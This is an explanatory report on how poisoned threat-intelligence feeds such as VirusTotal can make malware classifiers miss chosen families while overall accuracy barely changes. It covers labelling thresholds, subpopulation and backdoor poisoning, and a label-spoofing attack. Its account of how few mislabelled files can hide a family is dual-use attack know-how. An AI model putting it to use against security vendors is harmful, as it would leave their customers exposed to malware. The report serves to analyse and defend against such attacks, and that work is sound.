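# Poisoned Threat-Intelligence Feeds and Malware Classifiers That Miss Chosen Families

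## How do outside feeds train a malware classifier?

Malware is software built to do harm, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a file is malicious or benign (harmless). Antivirus companies run classifiers alongside an older method, the signature, which is a short byte sequence from a known malicious program that a scanner searches for in other files. Signatures do poorly against programs that no analyst has examined, and many such programs appear. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, according to Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) in *Trident*. A classifier can generalise from old examples to new files, but it needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor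 Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*.

They give that quantity as the main reason security companies use threat-intelligence feeds, which are streams of files, labels or indicators of attack that many contributors supply and security organisations share. Some contributors are strangers, and some of those strangers write malware. They can use the feeds for poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants. The error may be narrow, such as missing a single malware family, a group of malicious programs that share code or authorship and carry one name. What an attacker can achieve depends on how a file gets from a stranger's computer into a training set.

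### From submission to label

The best-known shared platform is VirusTotal, which Google owns. VirusTotal says it began as an exchange in which anyone could submit a suspicious file and receive results from several scanners, and antivirus companies received new samples in return. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service now uses over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, and users can submit through a browser or by script.

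When someone uploads a Windows program that VirusTotal has never received, antivirus engines scan it and VirusTotal writes a report with the file's fingerprint, the date of first submission and each engine's verdict. Subscribers to the VirusTotal feed receive a report for every submission and can download the files for seven days. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) covers a year of the feed from December 2020, with 328 million reports on 235 million distinct files. In the final month, when the researchers kept everything, about a million previously unknown files arrived each day, and about half of them were not flagged by any engine. Nobody can check that many files by hand, so a subscriber who trains on the feed is trusting the outsiders who decide what is in the files and which ones to send.

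The report contains no overall verdict, so whoever builds the training set has to make one, usually by counting the engines that flag the file and applying a threshold. In *EMBER* (2018), a public dataset drawn from 1.1 million Windows programs, Anderson and Roth labeled a file malicious when more than 40 vendors flagged it and benign when none did. They described the result as relatively "easy", since a file that 40 vendors agree on is seldom borderline. For *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), Yang, Chen and colleagues took about 150,000 Android apps from the research archive AndroZoo, set the threshold at only four engines, and discarded apps flagged by one to three. For *EMBER2024* (2025), a successor to EMBER with 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues required five engines whose makers have no known business relationship with one another.

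| Labelling rule | Benign | Malicious | A file that six engines flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Roth | no engine | more than 40 engines | meets neither condition |
| Yang and colleagues, *Jigsaw Puzzle* | no engine | four or more engines | malicious |
| Joyce and colleagues | no engine, after a re-scan at least 30 days later | five or more unrelated engines | malicious if at least five are unrelated |

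The files themselves don't determine how many engines must flag one before it is labeled malware. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, comes in eight versions, one for each threshold from one engine to eight, and recommends four. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) covers one study that used a threshold of four and another that used ten. The same paper warns about files that fall between benign and malicious, which it calls greyware. Dropping them makes the dataset tidier, but a deployed classifier will still encounter them.

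The engines' verdicts are also less independent than their number suggests. Joyce and colleagues require unrelated engines because some companies license another's engine, buy a competitor or share data. Kaspersky's *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3* (2016) alleged that some VirusTotal users copied other companies' verdicts, including the names. Kaspersky was attacking its competitors, and the complaint is ten years old. Still, where copying happens, six flags may reflect only one engine's judgement. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues call the reuse of antivirus output as training labels a "transitive trust dependency", in which the model learns the engines' mistakes. They exploit it through label spoofing, which means causing engines to give a file a wrong label that later training sets inherit.

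A report records what the engines detected on the day of the scan, so a file's label can depend on when it was scanned. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that 0.3% of new files drew no detections at first but were later flagged by several engines. At a million new files a day, that would be about 3,000 files, and a builder who applied the zero-engine rule immediately would label them all benign. The 30-day wait in EMBER2024 is meant to catch such cases, and Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 of them into a separate test set. The submitter also chooses when a file first appears, and EMBER2024 uses that date to sort files into training weeks and test weeks. Saul and colleagues note that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanners and revise them until no engine flags them.

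Family names come from the same reports, and the engines rarely agree on them. In a made-up example report from Joyce and colleagues, Microsoft's engine labels a file "Nemucod" and another engine labels it "cryxos". In *All in for security*, Raimund Genes, then technology chief of the antivirus company Trend Micro, recalls that vendors once planned to agree on a common name within a week of each discovery, but new malware came too fast. Software now reconciles the names. Yang and colleagues used a tool called Euphony for *Jigsaw Puzzle*, while Joyce and colleagues used ClarAVy, which weighs the engines' names statistically and attaches a confidence score to its choice. Neither tool can help when the engines provide too little information. About 16% of the malicious files in EMBER2024 have no family name, and van Liebergen and colleagues could not name 38% of new files on first sight. Measuring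 how well a classifier handles one family depends on these names being right.

### From label to model

A model needs each program converted into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the file. The vector can come from static analysis, which reads the file without running it, or from dynamic analysis, which runs the file in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and logs the processes it starts, the files it deletes and the system settings it changes. Malware authors can defeat static analysis fairly easily by encrypting or compressing their code. Dynamic analysis is harder to evade because the malware still has to do its damage, but sandboxes are slow and hard to set up safely. Severi and colleagues concentrate on static classifiers because many commercial products use them to stop a file before it runs.

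In EMBER, Anderson and Roth's code first extracts eight groups of readable facts about a program, including its size, the functions it imports from Windows, its sections and how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Counts and sizes go into the vector almost unchanged. Because one program may import ten functions and another a thousand, the code handles function names with the "hashing trick", which uses a fixed formula to assign each name to one of 1,024 slots and records what lands in each slot. The current version of the format turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. For Android apps, researchers commonly use ones and zeros instead to mark features such as whether an app requests a certain permission or calls a certain system function.

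Training then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, on average, over all the vectors in the set. In this basic form, every file counts equally. The EMBER vector doesn't record who submitted the file, and the label is only 0 or 1, so a file that 41 vendors flagged has the same weight as one that 60 flagged. A database may keep provenance, the record of where a sample and its label came from and how they changed, but it doesn't affect the model unless someone uses it to filter or weight the data before training.

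Joyce and colleagues trained their main benchmark model, a large set of decision trees, on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It flagged 94.48% of malicious files at a setting where it also wrongly flagged 1% of benign files.

### Why the training never stops

That figure describes a model at most three months old. Malicious and benign software both change, so a classifier becomes less accurate as it ages, a process called concept drift. Researchers usually track it with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and R is the detection rate. A perfect classifier scores 1. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on a year of Android apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Saul and colleagues found a smaller decline in a static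 classifier for Windows programs, from 0.975 to 0.91 over a year, while their own system, which adds sandbox behaviour, stayed at 0.975.

The speed of drift evidently depends on the platform and the data, and new families cause much of the damage. EMBER2024's benchmark classifier lost little performance overall during its 12 test weeks. But when Joyce and colleagues tested it on 75 families absent from the training set, a summary measure of its precision and detection rate (1 is perfect) was 0.90, compared with more than 0.99 for the full test set. A vendor that wants to catch new families needs recent examples of them, and a feed supplies those quickly, which also leaves little time for checking. In van Liebergen and colleagues' data, files reached VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appeared on users' devices.

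Expert labels are the obvious remedy, but they are scarce. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that analysts can review about 80 files a day, while some 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month. At that rate, analysts would review 2,400 files a month, under 1% of the new apps. Vendors may also take weeks to agree on how to label a newly discovered variant.

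Active learning directs analysts' limited time to the files where labels should help most. The current model scores incoming files, a selection rule picks the ones it is least certain about, analysts label them, and the team retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. The cycle then repeats. In Chen and colleagues' version, analysts supply both a verdict and a family name. Over seven years of Android data, a classifier trained once missed 38% of malicious apps on average. The best earlier active-learning method missed 14%, and Chen and colleagues' method missed 9% with 200 new labels a month. Longer periods are harder. Haque and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method on a 12-year dataset and measured an F1 of only 0.43.

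The label and name of the few files that reach an analyst no longer depend on a count of engines. But the rule still picks those files from an outside stream, and an attacker can try to influence what looks unfamiliar. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) covers attacks on the drift detectors themselves. Doing without analysts is also risky. Chen and colleagues point to DroidEvolver, an earlier system that retrained on its own guesses, where errors soon led to more errors even without an attacker.

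### Two kinds of attack, two kinds of attacker

Most research on fooling malware classifiers has dealt with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and modifies a malicious file until the trained model classifies it as benign. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data that will be used to train the next model. Severi and colleagues argue that poisoning takes more effort at the outset but can achieve more, because a single success may let many different malicious programs through. Regular retraining helps the defender against evasion because evasive files can be added to the training data, but each round also gives a poisoner another chance to insert bad data.

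What an attacker can do depends on their position. A contributor controls the contents of the files they submit and the date of submission, and can read the resulting report on VirusTotal. But the engines produce the verdicts, the dataset builder sets the threshold, and the company usually trains the model in-house. Severi and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need control of the labelling procedure to flip labels outright, so they study clean-label poisoning, in which every injected file has its correct label. Label spoofing gives a contributor some influence over labels, but only through the engines.

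An intruder who controls the feed itself, perhaps through a stolen administrator account, is in a far stronger position than one who can only submit files. The intruder could relabel files that honest contributors sent in, rename families, backdate records or hold back every new sample of one family, without having to fool any antivirus engine. Screening submissions would not help, because the changes would come after the screening. The defence would have to come from the feed operator's own security and from independent copies of the original records. Severi and colleagues, Lan and colleagues and the *Jigsaw Puzzle* team all assume an attacker who supplies files, so their success rates don't show how hard it would be to break into a feed.

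### What is known about vendors' training data

Public research datasets rely on antivirus verdicts for their labels. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace labels in EMBER to VirusTotal and find that two other large Windows datasets, SOREL-20M and BODMAS, also draw on vendors' verdicts. They point out that ordinary users can submit files to VirusTotal and subscribers collect the analysed samples, so an attacker could introduce samples into a dataset without access to its builder's systems.

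It is harder to find out how commercial classifiers are trained. Severi and colleagues, two of whom worked at the security company FireEye, write that vendors often rely on crowdsourced feeds and may add small sets of files they have vetted themselves. Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions, only that someone downstream trains on the labels. Large vendors also have other sources. Joyce and colleagues list data from customers' machines, exchange agreements between companies and commercial feeds.

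Van Liebergen and colleagues compared the VirusTotal feed with one large vendor's customer data over the same month. The customer data covered 17 times as many files, but the feed held nearly eight times as much detected malware (14.8 million files against 1.9 million). Even a company with tens of millions of customers therefore has good reason to take its malicious examples from a shared feed. The two sources also had different mixes of malware families, so a model trained only on the feed would learn from a different mix than its users face.

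VirusTotal says that its partners "use results to improve their own systems", which could mean retraining a model or just writing a signature. The bluntest public statements about this use come from a 2016 dispute, when VirusTotal began requiring security companies to add their scanners to its public service if they wanted to keep receiving other companies' results. Genes, of Trend Micro, welcomed the change and accused newer competitors of using VirusTotal as a "training pool" for their machine learning. Genes also said that Trend Micro itself took in roughly 700,000 files a day from customers, its own searches and exchanges that included VirusTotal. SecurityWeek reported that the newer companies were "appalled at the accusations", and The Star's *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016) reported experts' fears that cutting these companies off would expose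 their customers to hackers. Everyone quoted had a commercial interest, but both sides treated access to the shared data as important to their business.

The 2016 principle still holds. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced a tier that guarantees its engine partners continued access to feeds. None of its new tiers is open to security vendors that contribute no detections. Many of the companies that receive the data therefore also supply verdicts through their own engines. If one of them trains on those verdicts, an error can return to the platform as a new detection that appears independent.

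None of these accounts reports what share of any commercial model's training set comes from a shared feed. To judge a particular product, a customer would have to ask its vendor where the benign files come from, who or what assigns the labels, and how long the vendor holds a new file before training the model on it.

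## How can a classifier miss one family while its overall accuracy stays high?

Suppose a vendor tests a new classifier on 100,000 files. Half are malicious, and 200 of those belong to one family. The old classifier caught 98% of that family, or 196 files. The new one catches 5%, or 10 files. It misses 186 more of the family's files, yet the detection rate over all 50,000 malicious files falls by only 0.37 percentage points. Accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, falls by 0.19 points.

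The overall detection rate is an average of the rates for each family, weighted by the family's share of the malware. A fall in one family's rate therefore lowers the overall rate by that fall multiplied by the family's share, here 0.93 × 0.004, or about 0.37 percentage points. Adding benign files to the test makes the drop in accuracy smaller still. If the vendor tested the same malware with nine benign files for every malicious one, accuracy would drop by only 0.04 points.

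Whether anyone would notice the loss depends on how much accuracy normally changes between updates. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, measured this for FireEye on the EMBER data. Krisiloff trained a classifier on files from January to August 2017, retrained it with its own mistakes from September and October added to the data, and tested both versions on November and December. Accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%. A poisoned update that gained those 0.23 points elsewhere and lost 0.19 on one family would still look like a slight improvement. Even without an attacker, the retrained model made 246 errors that the older one had not, or 0.12% of the test files. The vendor's 186 new misses come to 0.19%, which is higher but not high enough to cause much alarm.

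Android detectors can vary more. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measures "negative flips", files that the old model classified correctly but the updated one gets wrong. A detector updated on all the old and new data together newly missed an average of 1.16% of the malware in one dataset and 0.54% in another. Among 50,000 malicious files, that would be 580 or 270 new misses, both more than 186. Methods that update a model without revisiting all the old data did worse, at up to 3–6% depending on the detector. These detectors had F1 scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, so a stronger commercial classifier would presumably flip fewer files.

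Ghiani and colleagues also explain why accuracy is a poor guide to such losses. The change in accuracy between two versions is the share of files newly classified correctly minus the share newly classified wrongly, so an update that corrects 3% of files and newly misclassifies another 3% leaves accuracy unchanged. In the worked example, the concentration of new errors in a single family is therefore more suspicious than their total number, and a vendor can see it only by sorting the errors by family.

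### Most families are small

A missed family has little effect on a classifier's overall scores only if it is a small part of the malware. The Android dataset used in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang et al.) contained 149,534 apps, of which 14,775 were malicious. The malicious apps came from 400 families, which averaged about 37 apps each but ranged from one to 2,897. The 13 largest families held 80% of the malware, so the other 387 averaged fewer than eight apps each. If a classifier went from catching every app in a 37-app family to catching none, its detection rate across all the malware would fall by 0.25 percentage points and its accuracy by 0.025.

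Windows malware families are similarly uneven in size. Joyce and colleagues found 6,787 named families in EMBER2024, and 3,124 of them had five files or fewer. Twelve families had more than 10,000 files each and together made up 34% of the malicious files. In *AndroTruth* (2025), an Android dataset built from security experts' technical reports, ten families account for 52% of the samples, while 91 families have fewer than ten samples each.

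The largest family in *AndroTruth*, Godfather, makes up 14% of the samples. If its detection rate fell from 98% to 5%, the overall rate would drop by 13 points, which any vendor would notice. An attacker who hides a small family is much less likely to be noticed. But these sizes count the distinct files researchers collected, not victims, so a family with few files can still do a lot of harm.

### Target damage and collateral damage

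Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a formal way to describe what such an attacker wants. Let f be the model trained on clean data and f′ the model trained on the same data plus the poison. Let G be the group of files that the attacker wants misclassified, and let y be the correct label of a file x. Then:

Target damage: T = P(f′(x) ≠ y | x in G) − P(f(x) ≠ y | x in G)

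Collateral damage: C = P(f′(x) ≠ y | x not in G) − P(f(x) ≠ y | x not in G)

T is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and C is the rise outside it. Jagielski and colleagues measure both on test data that neither the attacker nor the model has seen, so an attack succeeds only if it raises the error rate on new members of the group.

If the group makes up a share g of all files, the total loss of accuracy is gT + (1 − g)C. In the worked example, g is 0.002, T is 0.93 and C is zero, so the loss is 0.19 points. If the attack also raised the error rate on all other files by one point (C = 0.01), the total loss would be 1.18 points, more than six times as large. Because nearly all files are outside the family, a little collateral damage is much easier to notice than the near-total loss of the family.

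The main types of poisoning differ in G, the set of files the attacker wants misclassified. An availability attack aims to lower overall accuracy, so G contains every file, and there are no others on which the attacker needs to preserve accuracy. A targeted attack, in the narrow sense used in this literature, aims at one file or a short list of files that the attacker already has. A subpopulation attack falls between these two, aiming at a whole group, such as a malware family, including members that don't exist yet. In a backdoor attack, G consists of files that carry the trigger.

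| Type of poisoning | Files the attacker wants misclassified | Files the attacker wants left alone | Does the attacker have to add a trigger to each file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | all files | none | no |
| Targeted | one or a few known files | all others | no |
| Subpopulation | every member of a group | files outside the group | no |
| Backdoor | files with the trigger | files without the trigger | yes |

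The last column matters for malware because a subpopulation attack works on unmodified files. If one succeeded against a family, the classifier would miss copies already in circulation. A backdoor protects only files to which the malware author has added the trigger, so the classifier would still catch older copies.

But a subpopulation attack is also easier to find, because measuring the detection rate on ordinary samples of the family can expose it. The same test wouldn't expose a backdoor, because ordinary samples don't carry the trigger. In the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack, which ties a trigger to a single family, Yang and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.923 to 0.928 for the backdoored models on ordinary files, compared with 0.926 for the clean model.

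### Poisoning one group

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add examples to the training data and can't see that data or the model's parameters. The attacker has separate data from the same source and, in most of the experiments, knows what type of model the victim uses.

The attacker chooses a group and adds examples from it to the training data with the wrong label. They can define the group by existing annotations, such as age and education in census records, or train their own model and look for clusters of examples that it represents in similar ways. In both cases the group should be distinct from the rest of the data, so that the victim's model can learn the false label as a local exception with little effect on its other predictions. If the group overlaps with neighbouring data, the model makes more errors there too.

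These experiments used small photographs, faces, film reviews and census records, not malware. The best-known result is from Jagielski and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object. They report a 74% error rate on one group after adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000, a poisoning rate of about 0.5%.

That group was the worst affected of 100 clusters. When the researchers added as many poisoned images as each cluster had members, target damage averaged 62 points across the five worst-affected clusters, and collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. A 1.3-point drop is modest for a photograph classifier that started at 86% accuracy, but it would more than double the errors of a malware classifier with 99.1% accuracy, like Krisiloff's. Collateral damage ranged from roughly none on one film-review model to 2.9 points on one face model, so we can't assume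 the CIFAR-10 figure holds for malware. The worked example has no collateral damage, which is more favorable to the attacker than most of these results.

The attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment had two advantages that a malware author may lack. First, the attacker knew the victim's type of model. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different type of network to find the clusters, target damage on the worst group fell from 74 points to about 17. Second, the attacker could choose any group. A malware author normally wants to protect their own family, however hard it is to attack, which is closer to choosing a group by annotation. On the census data, with two poisoned records for each genuine one, target damage averaged 19.5 points for the five worst annotated groups, compared with 36.7 for the five worst clusters. A malware family might be easier to target than a census category because its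 members share code, but these data don't show whether it is.

Another obstacle is that every poisoned example in this attack has a wrong label, and a contributor to a threat-intelligence feed can't write labels directly.

### When a learner cannot resist

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no automatic defence can stop a subpopulation attack. They consider a training set of n examples drawn from k non-overlapping groups, and a learning method that can tell which group each example belongs to. The method is "locally dependent" if its decision about a group depends only on the labels inside that group. Theorem 7.1 states that, for such a method, an attacker can always find a poisoning set of at most n/k examples that will, more likely than not, change the resulting classifier.

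In the proof, n examples are divided among k groups, so the smallest group has at most n/k of them. The attacker adds a copy of each example in that group with the opposite label. The group then contains as many false labels as true ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Since the method uses only data from that group, it has no other way to tell which labels are true.

When the groups differ in size, as malware families do, the attack can require far fewer poisoned examples. If the smallest group has an expected share s of the data, fewer than 2sn poisoned examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−sn/2). Jagielski and colleagues consider 1,000 examples in five groups, the smallest with a share of 1%. The n/k bound is 200 poisoned examples, while the second bound is 20 and holds with a probability above 99%.

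This result concerns the smallest group, which may not be the attacker's target. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for any group when an attacker flips labels in the training set. Once more than half of a group's labels are false, a locally dependent method that minimises its errors must assign the false label to the entire group.

This explanation assumes local dependence, under which a malware classifier would judge each family solely by the labels of that family's own files. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that local dependence holds for some simple methods, including k-nearest neighbours, which labels a new example based on the most similar training examples. For neural networks, there is some empirical support but no general proof. In practice, families share features, such as the system functions they call or the way they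 compress their code. Correctly labelled files from other families therefore also push the model towards classifying the target family as malicious, and the attacker has to overcome their influence too.

The experiments fell short of the theorem's worst case. Some groups were hard to attack, and no group fell to 0% accuracy, even with two poisoned examples for each genuine one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the models may not make decisions group by group. Gupta and colleagues loosen the definition to let a model's prediction for one example differ somewhat from its predictions for the whole group. But they prove their result only for the case with no difference, and argue by intuition that small differences would not help the defender much.

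The impossibility result also applies only to defences that run without human input. Jagielski and colleagues note that a varied and carefully annotated validation set could expose an attack in progress, if the defender knows which groups to check. Where family names are reliable, malware analysts are better placed than most to know this, because they already sort malware into families.

### Why some groups resist

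In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for properties that make a group hard to poison. They used linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, on 1,430 artificial datasets and on census records. For each group, they searched for the smallest poisoning set that made the classifier misclassify at least half of its members, and expressed the set's size as a percentage of the clean training data.

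Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily. In one such dataset, the hardest group needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. The groups differed much more when the classes were well separated, and in one dataset the poison needed ranged from about 5% to almost 36% of the clean data. Good malware classifiers separate most malicious files from benign ones, so they may resemble the second case, in which the amount of poison needed depends heavily on the group.

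Rose and colleagues found that a quantity they call the model loss difference best predicted how hard a group was to poison. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it did not predict this. Loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise. To calculate the difference, the researchers looked for a model that gets the target group wrong but fits the clean training data as well as possible, and compared its loss with that of the clean model. If the difference is small, a model can misclassify the group and still fit the rest of the data well, so the group is easy to poison. A group that sits among other examples with the same correct label is harder to poison, because moving the decision boundary past it would misclassify those examples too.

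A group's vulnerability is hard to guess from its description. In the census data, two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in their recorded relationship status. They were similar in size and the clean model classified both perfectly, but attacking one took poison equal to 7% of the clean data, compared with only 2% for the other. Some groups were easier to attack because they had many neighbours with the opposite label, but vulnerability varied widely even among groups that were alike in this respect. By analogy, a malware family that resembles benign software might be easier to poison than one that shares most of its features with other malware.

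Larger models also generally suffered more target damage in the 1,626 poisoning experiments that Gupta and colleagues ran on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. The strongest attack they ran on all three datasets flipped two-thirds of a group's labels. Under that attack, average target damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest on the census data, 45% higher on the comments and 22% higher on the photographs. They suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise unusual groups, and so to learn a false exception for one of them.

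The effect depended on the size of the group. Average target damage was only 4 points for the smallest groups of comments and 9 points for the smallest groups of photographs, apparently because the models did not extend the false labels to new members. Large groups had high target damage in every model. The models differed most on medium-sized groups. For one group of 314 comments, target damage was 2 points in the smallest language model and 82 points in a larger one.

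This seems to conflict with Rose and colleagues, who found no link between a group's size and how hard it is to attack, but the two teams tested different things. Rose and colleagues searched for the smallest successful attack on each group. Gupta and colleagues flipped a fixed fraction of each group's labels, so the attacker had far more false labels in a large group than in a small one. They also used mostly neural networks instead of linear classifiers.

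Neither team used malware, and none of the three poisoning studies tested ensembles of decision trees, which Joyce and colleagues used for their EMBER2024 benchmark. If the pattern in *Fragile Giants* held for malware, the thousands of families with five files or fewer would be hard to poison, although missing one would barely change overall accuracy. The largest families would be easier to poison, but missing one would noticeably lower overall accuracy. Medium-sized families would then be the most exposed, perhaps including the 200-file family in the worked example.

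## What can wrong labels in a feed do?

A subpopulation attack uses files that resemble the target family but carry the wrong label. To see how such files change a model, suppose a vendor gives each file two scores from 0 to 10, x for how much of its code is compressed and y for how many sensitive system functions it calls. The training set has 1,000 files: 500 benign files near the point (2, 2), 490 assorted malware files near (8, 8), and 10 files from one malware family near (5, 5). The classifier separates the files with a straight line and labels everything above it malicious. The line x + y = 7 classifies all 1,000 files correctly.

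An attacker then adds 20 files near (5, 5) with the label "benign". These files overlap the family so closely that any straight line puts both groups on the same side.

| Decision boundary | Verdict on the family's 10 files | Verdict on the attacker's 20 files | Disagreements with the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = 7 | malicious | malicious | 20 |
| x + y = 13 | benign | benign | 10 |

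Training selects the second line because that line disagrees with fewer labels. New versions of the family will also land near (5, 5), and the classifier will miss them. It handles other files as well as before, so its accuracy on correctly labelled test files with the same mix of files falls only from 100% to 99%. The poisoning rate is about 2%.

The attacker would need more mislabelled files if the family had malicious neighbours, as in Rose and colleagues' experiments. If there were another 100 malicious files near (5, 5), moving the line past them would create 110 disagreements, so the attacker would need at least 111 mislabelled files.

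Real classifiers use thousands of features. A flexible model can change its decision boundary around one family without affecting neighbouring families, which helps the attacker. But it may also learn a feature that distinguishes the attacker's files from the real family, and then the false labels have little effect on how it classifies that family.

Mislabeling a minority of a class's examples sometimes seems to be enough to make a classifier miss that class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which concerns vehicles, not malware, flipping 48 training labels (0.5%) from "truck" to "car" made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks were about 3% of the training data, so the attacker had flipped roughly one truck label in six. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, which is a little odd because, by the paper's formula, misclassifying nearly all trucks should lower it by about 2.9 points.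 Perhaps the clean model already misclassified many trucks.

### Early attacks on malware classifiers

Sasaki, Hidano and colleagues brought targeted poisoning to malware detection in 2019. Their algorithm generates training points that make a classifier label chosen malware as benign. *Stronger Targeted Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Detection* (Narisada and colleagues, 2020) reports that this algorithm had an attack success rate of 85% at a poisoning rate of 15%. The paper's new algorithm reached 91% at the same poisoning rate and ran about 1,000 times faster. It also presents an attack designed to evade data sanitisation, which removes suspicious training examples.

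These results are mainly of historical interest. The 2019 algorithm limited the added error on other data to 10%, but even 1% would be noticeable at a vendor whose accuracy normally changes by a fraction of a point between updates.

A poisoning rate of 15% is also implausible for a large feed. VirusTotal receives about a million new files each day, so an attacker would have to send roughly 176,000 more each day to make up 15% of the total. Training on a random sample of the feed doesn't make this easier for the attacker, because the sample will contain the attacker's files in about the same proportion. Even a much smaller source would require a long effort. MalwareBazaar, a site where security researchers share malware, received 635,000 unique samples between September 2020 and November 2023, according to *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024). Supplying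 15% of them would have meant sending about 80 files a day for more than three years. Software could generate that many files, but it would be hard to hide that they came from one place. A research dataset of a few thousand files is a more realistic target for poisoning at this rate.

### What half a percent of mislabelled files can do

Much less poison was enough in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). Košťál and Jureček ran Windows malware through five programs designed to alter malicious files so that they get past a classifier but still do the same things. This produced 44,347 altered files from 17 families and another 33,596 sorted by type, such as trojan or spyware. They did not check whether the altered files still worked.

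In their poisoning experiment, Košťál and Jureček assume that such files spread and that a vendor labels them with a separate classifier, which also sometimes mistakes them for benign. For each collection, they trained 99 models, varying the altered files' share of the training set from 0.1% to 20% and the fraction of those files labelled benign from none to all. The models were ensembles of decision trees using EMBER features, a common design that the three subpopulation studies had not tested.

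In the family-sorted collection, 26.1% of the altered files held out of training got past the clean model. When altered files, all wrongly labeled, made up 0.5% of the training set, 92.8% of the held-out altered files got past the resulting model. The F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.9960 for both models. Even when altered files made up 20% of the training set, F1 never fell below 0.989, so a vendor watching only that score would have seen almost no change.

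Mislabelling only some of the altered files also increased evasion at every poisoning rate when at least a fifth of them had the wrong label. When a tenth or fewer were mislabelled, the altered files generally made the model better at catching others like them. Wrong labels did less harm in the type-sorted collection, but its clean model already missed 72.9% of altered files.

The altered files in these experiments came from all 17 families, and Košťál and Jureček report one evasion rate for the whole collection, so the experiments did not hide a particular family. The steady F1 score indicates that the poisoned model still caught nearly all the unmodified malware in the test set. The model had probably learned to treat traces left by the alteration programs as signs of harmless software. This is closer to a backdoor than to a subpopulation attack, because a malware author would have to alter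 each new file to benefit.

There is also reason to doubt that a commercial model would react so sharply. The clean model trained on the 17 families caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type-sorted collection, while the model trained on types caught 87.7% of the malware in the family-sorted one. Košťál and Jureček attribute the low rate to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training files instead of general signs of malware. They believe the 17 families contained too many similar files.

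The researchers also assigned the wrong labels themselves. In a training set the size of EMBER2024, 0.5% would be 16,000 files. An attacker would need all of them to pass as benign to match the fully mislabelled case. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček checked on VirusTotal resisted the altered files well, although some other engines were easy to fool. A vendor that counts verdicts from many engines would therefore label many of these files correctly, which the experiment suggests would strengthen its model.

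### Making engines flag harmless files

Lan and colleagues tested whether an outsider can get antivirus engines to produce wrong labels. Their label spoofing attack makes benign Android apps look malicious by adding a small piece of known malware to each one, in a place that common feature extractors ignore. The added piece did not make the app harmful, but the engines recognised it and flagged the app. A classifier trained on the result would receive the features of an ordinary benign app with the label "malicious".

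The researchers uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal. Every one was flagged, on average by 13 of the 62 engines, which is well above the thresholds of four or five that some dataset builders use. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 benign apps without adding malware, and no engine flagged them. A tool that reconciles engines' family names consistently gave the spoofed apps the name of the added malware. The attacker can therefore also choose the family name, and could fill that family's records with harmless apps.

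To avoid polluting public data further, Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack. They took about 40,000 apps, half benign and half from 196 malware families, and trained models on 80% of them. They then changed the labels of some benign training apps to "malicious" and measured how much real malware the retrained models caught. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they changed the labels of 328 apps. The models used three sets of features: Drebin (permissions, system calls and network addresses), MaMaDroid (sequences of system calls) and MalScan (which functions call which others).

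| Features and model | Detection rate with 0.1% false alarms, clean → 1% poisoned | Detection rate with 1% false alarms, clean → 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% → 56.9% | 92.4% → 91.4% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% → 83.9% | 96.5% → 96.0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% → 43.3% | 90.3% → 88.3% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% → 56.4% | 85.8% → 85.0% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% → 66.0% | 88.4% → 88.5% |

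Labeling benign apps as malicious makes a model miss malware because the vendor limits false alarms. The poisoned model gives benign apps higher malice scores, so the vendor has to raise the score that triggers an alarm, and some real malware then falls below it.

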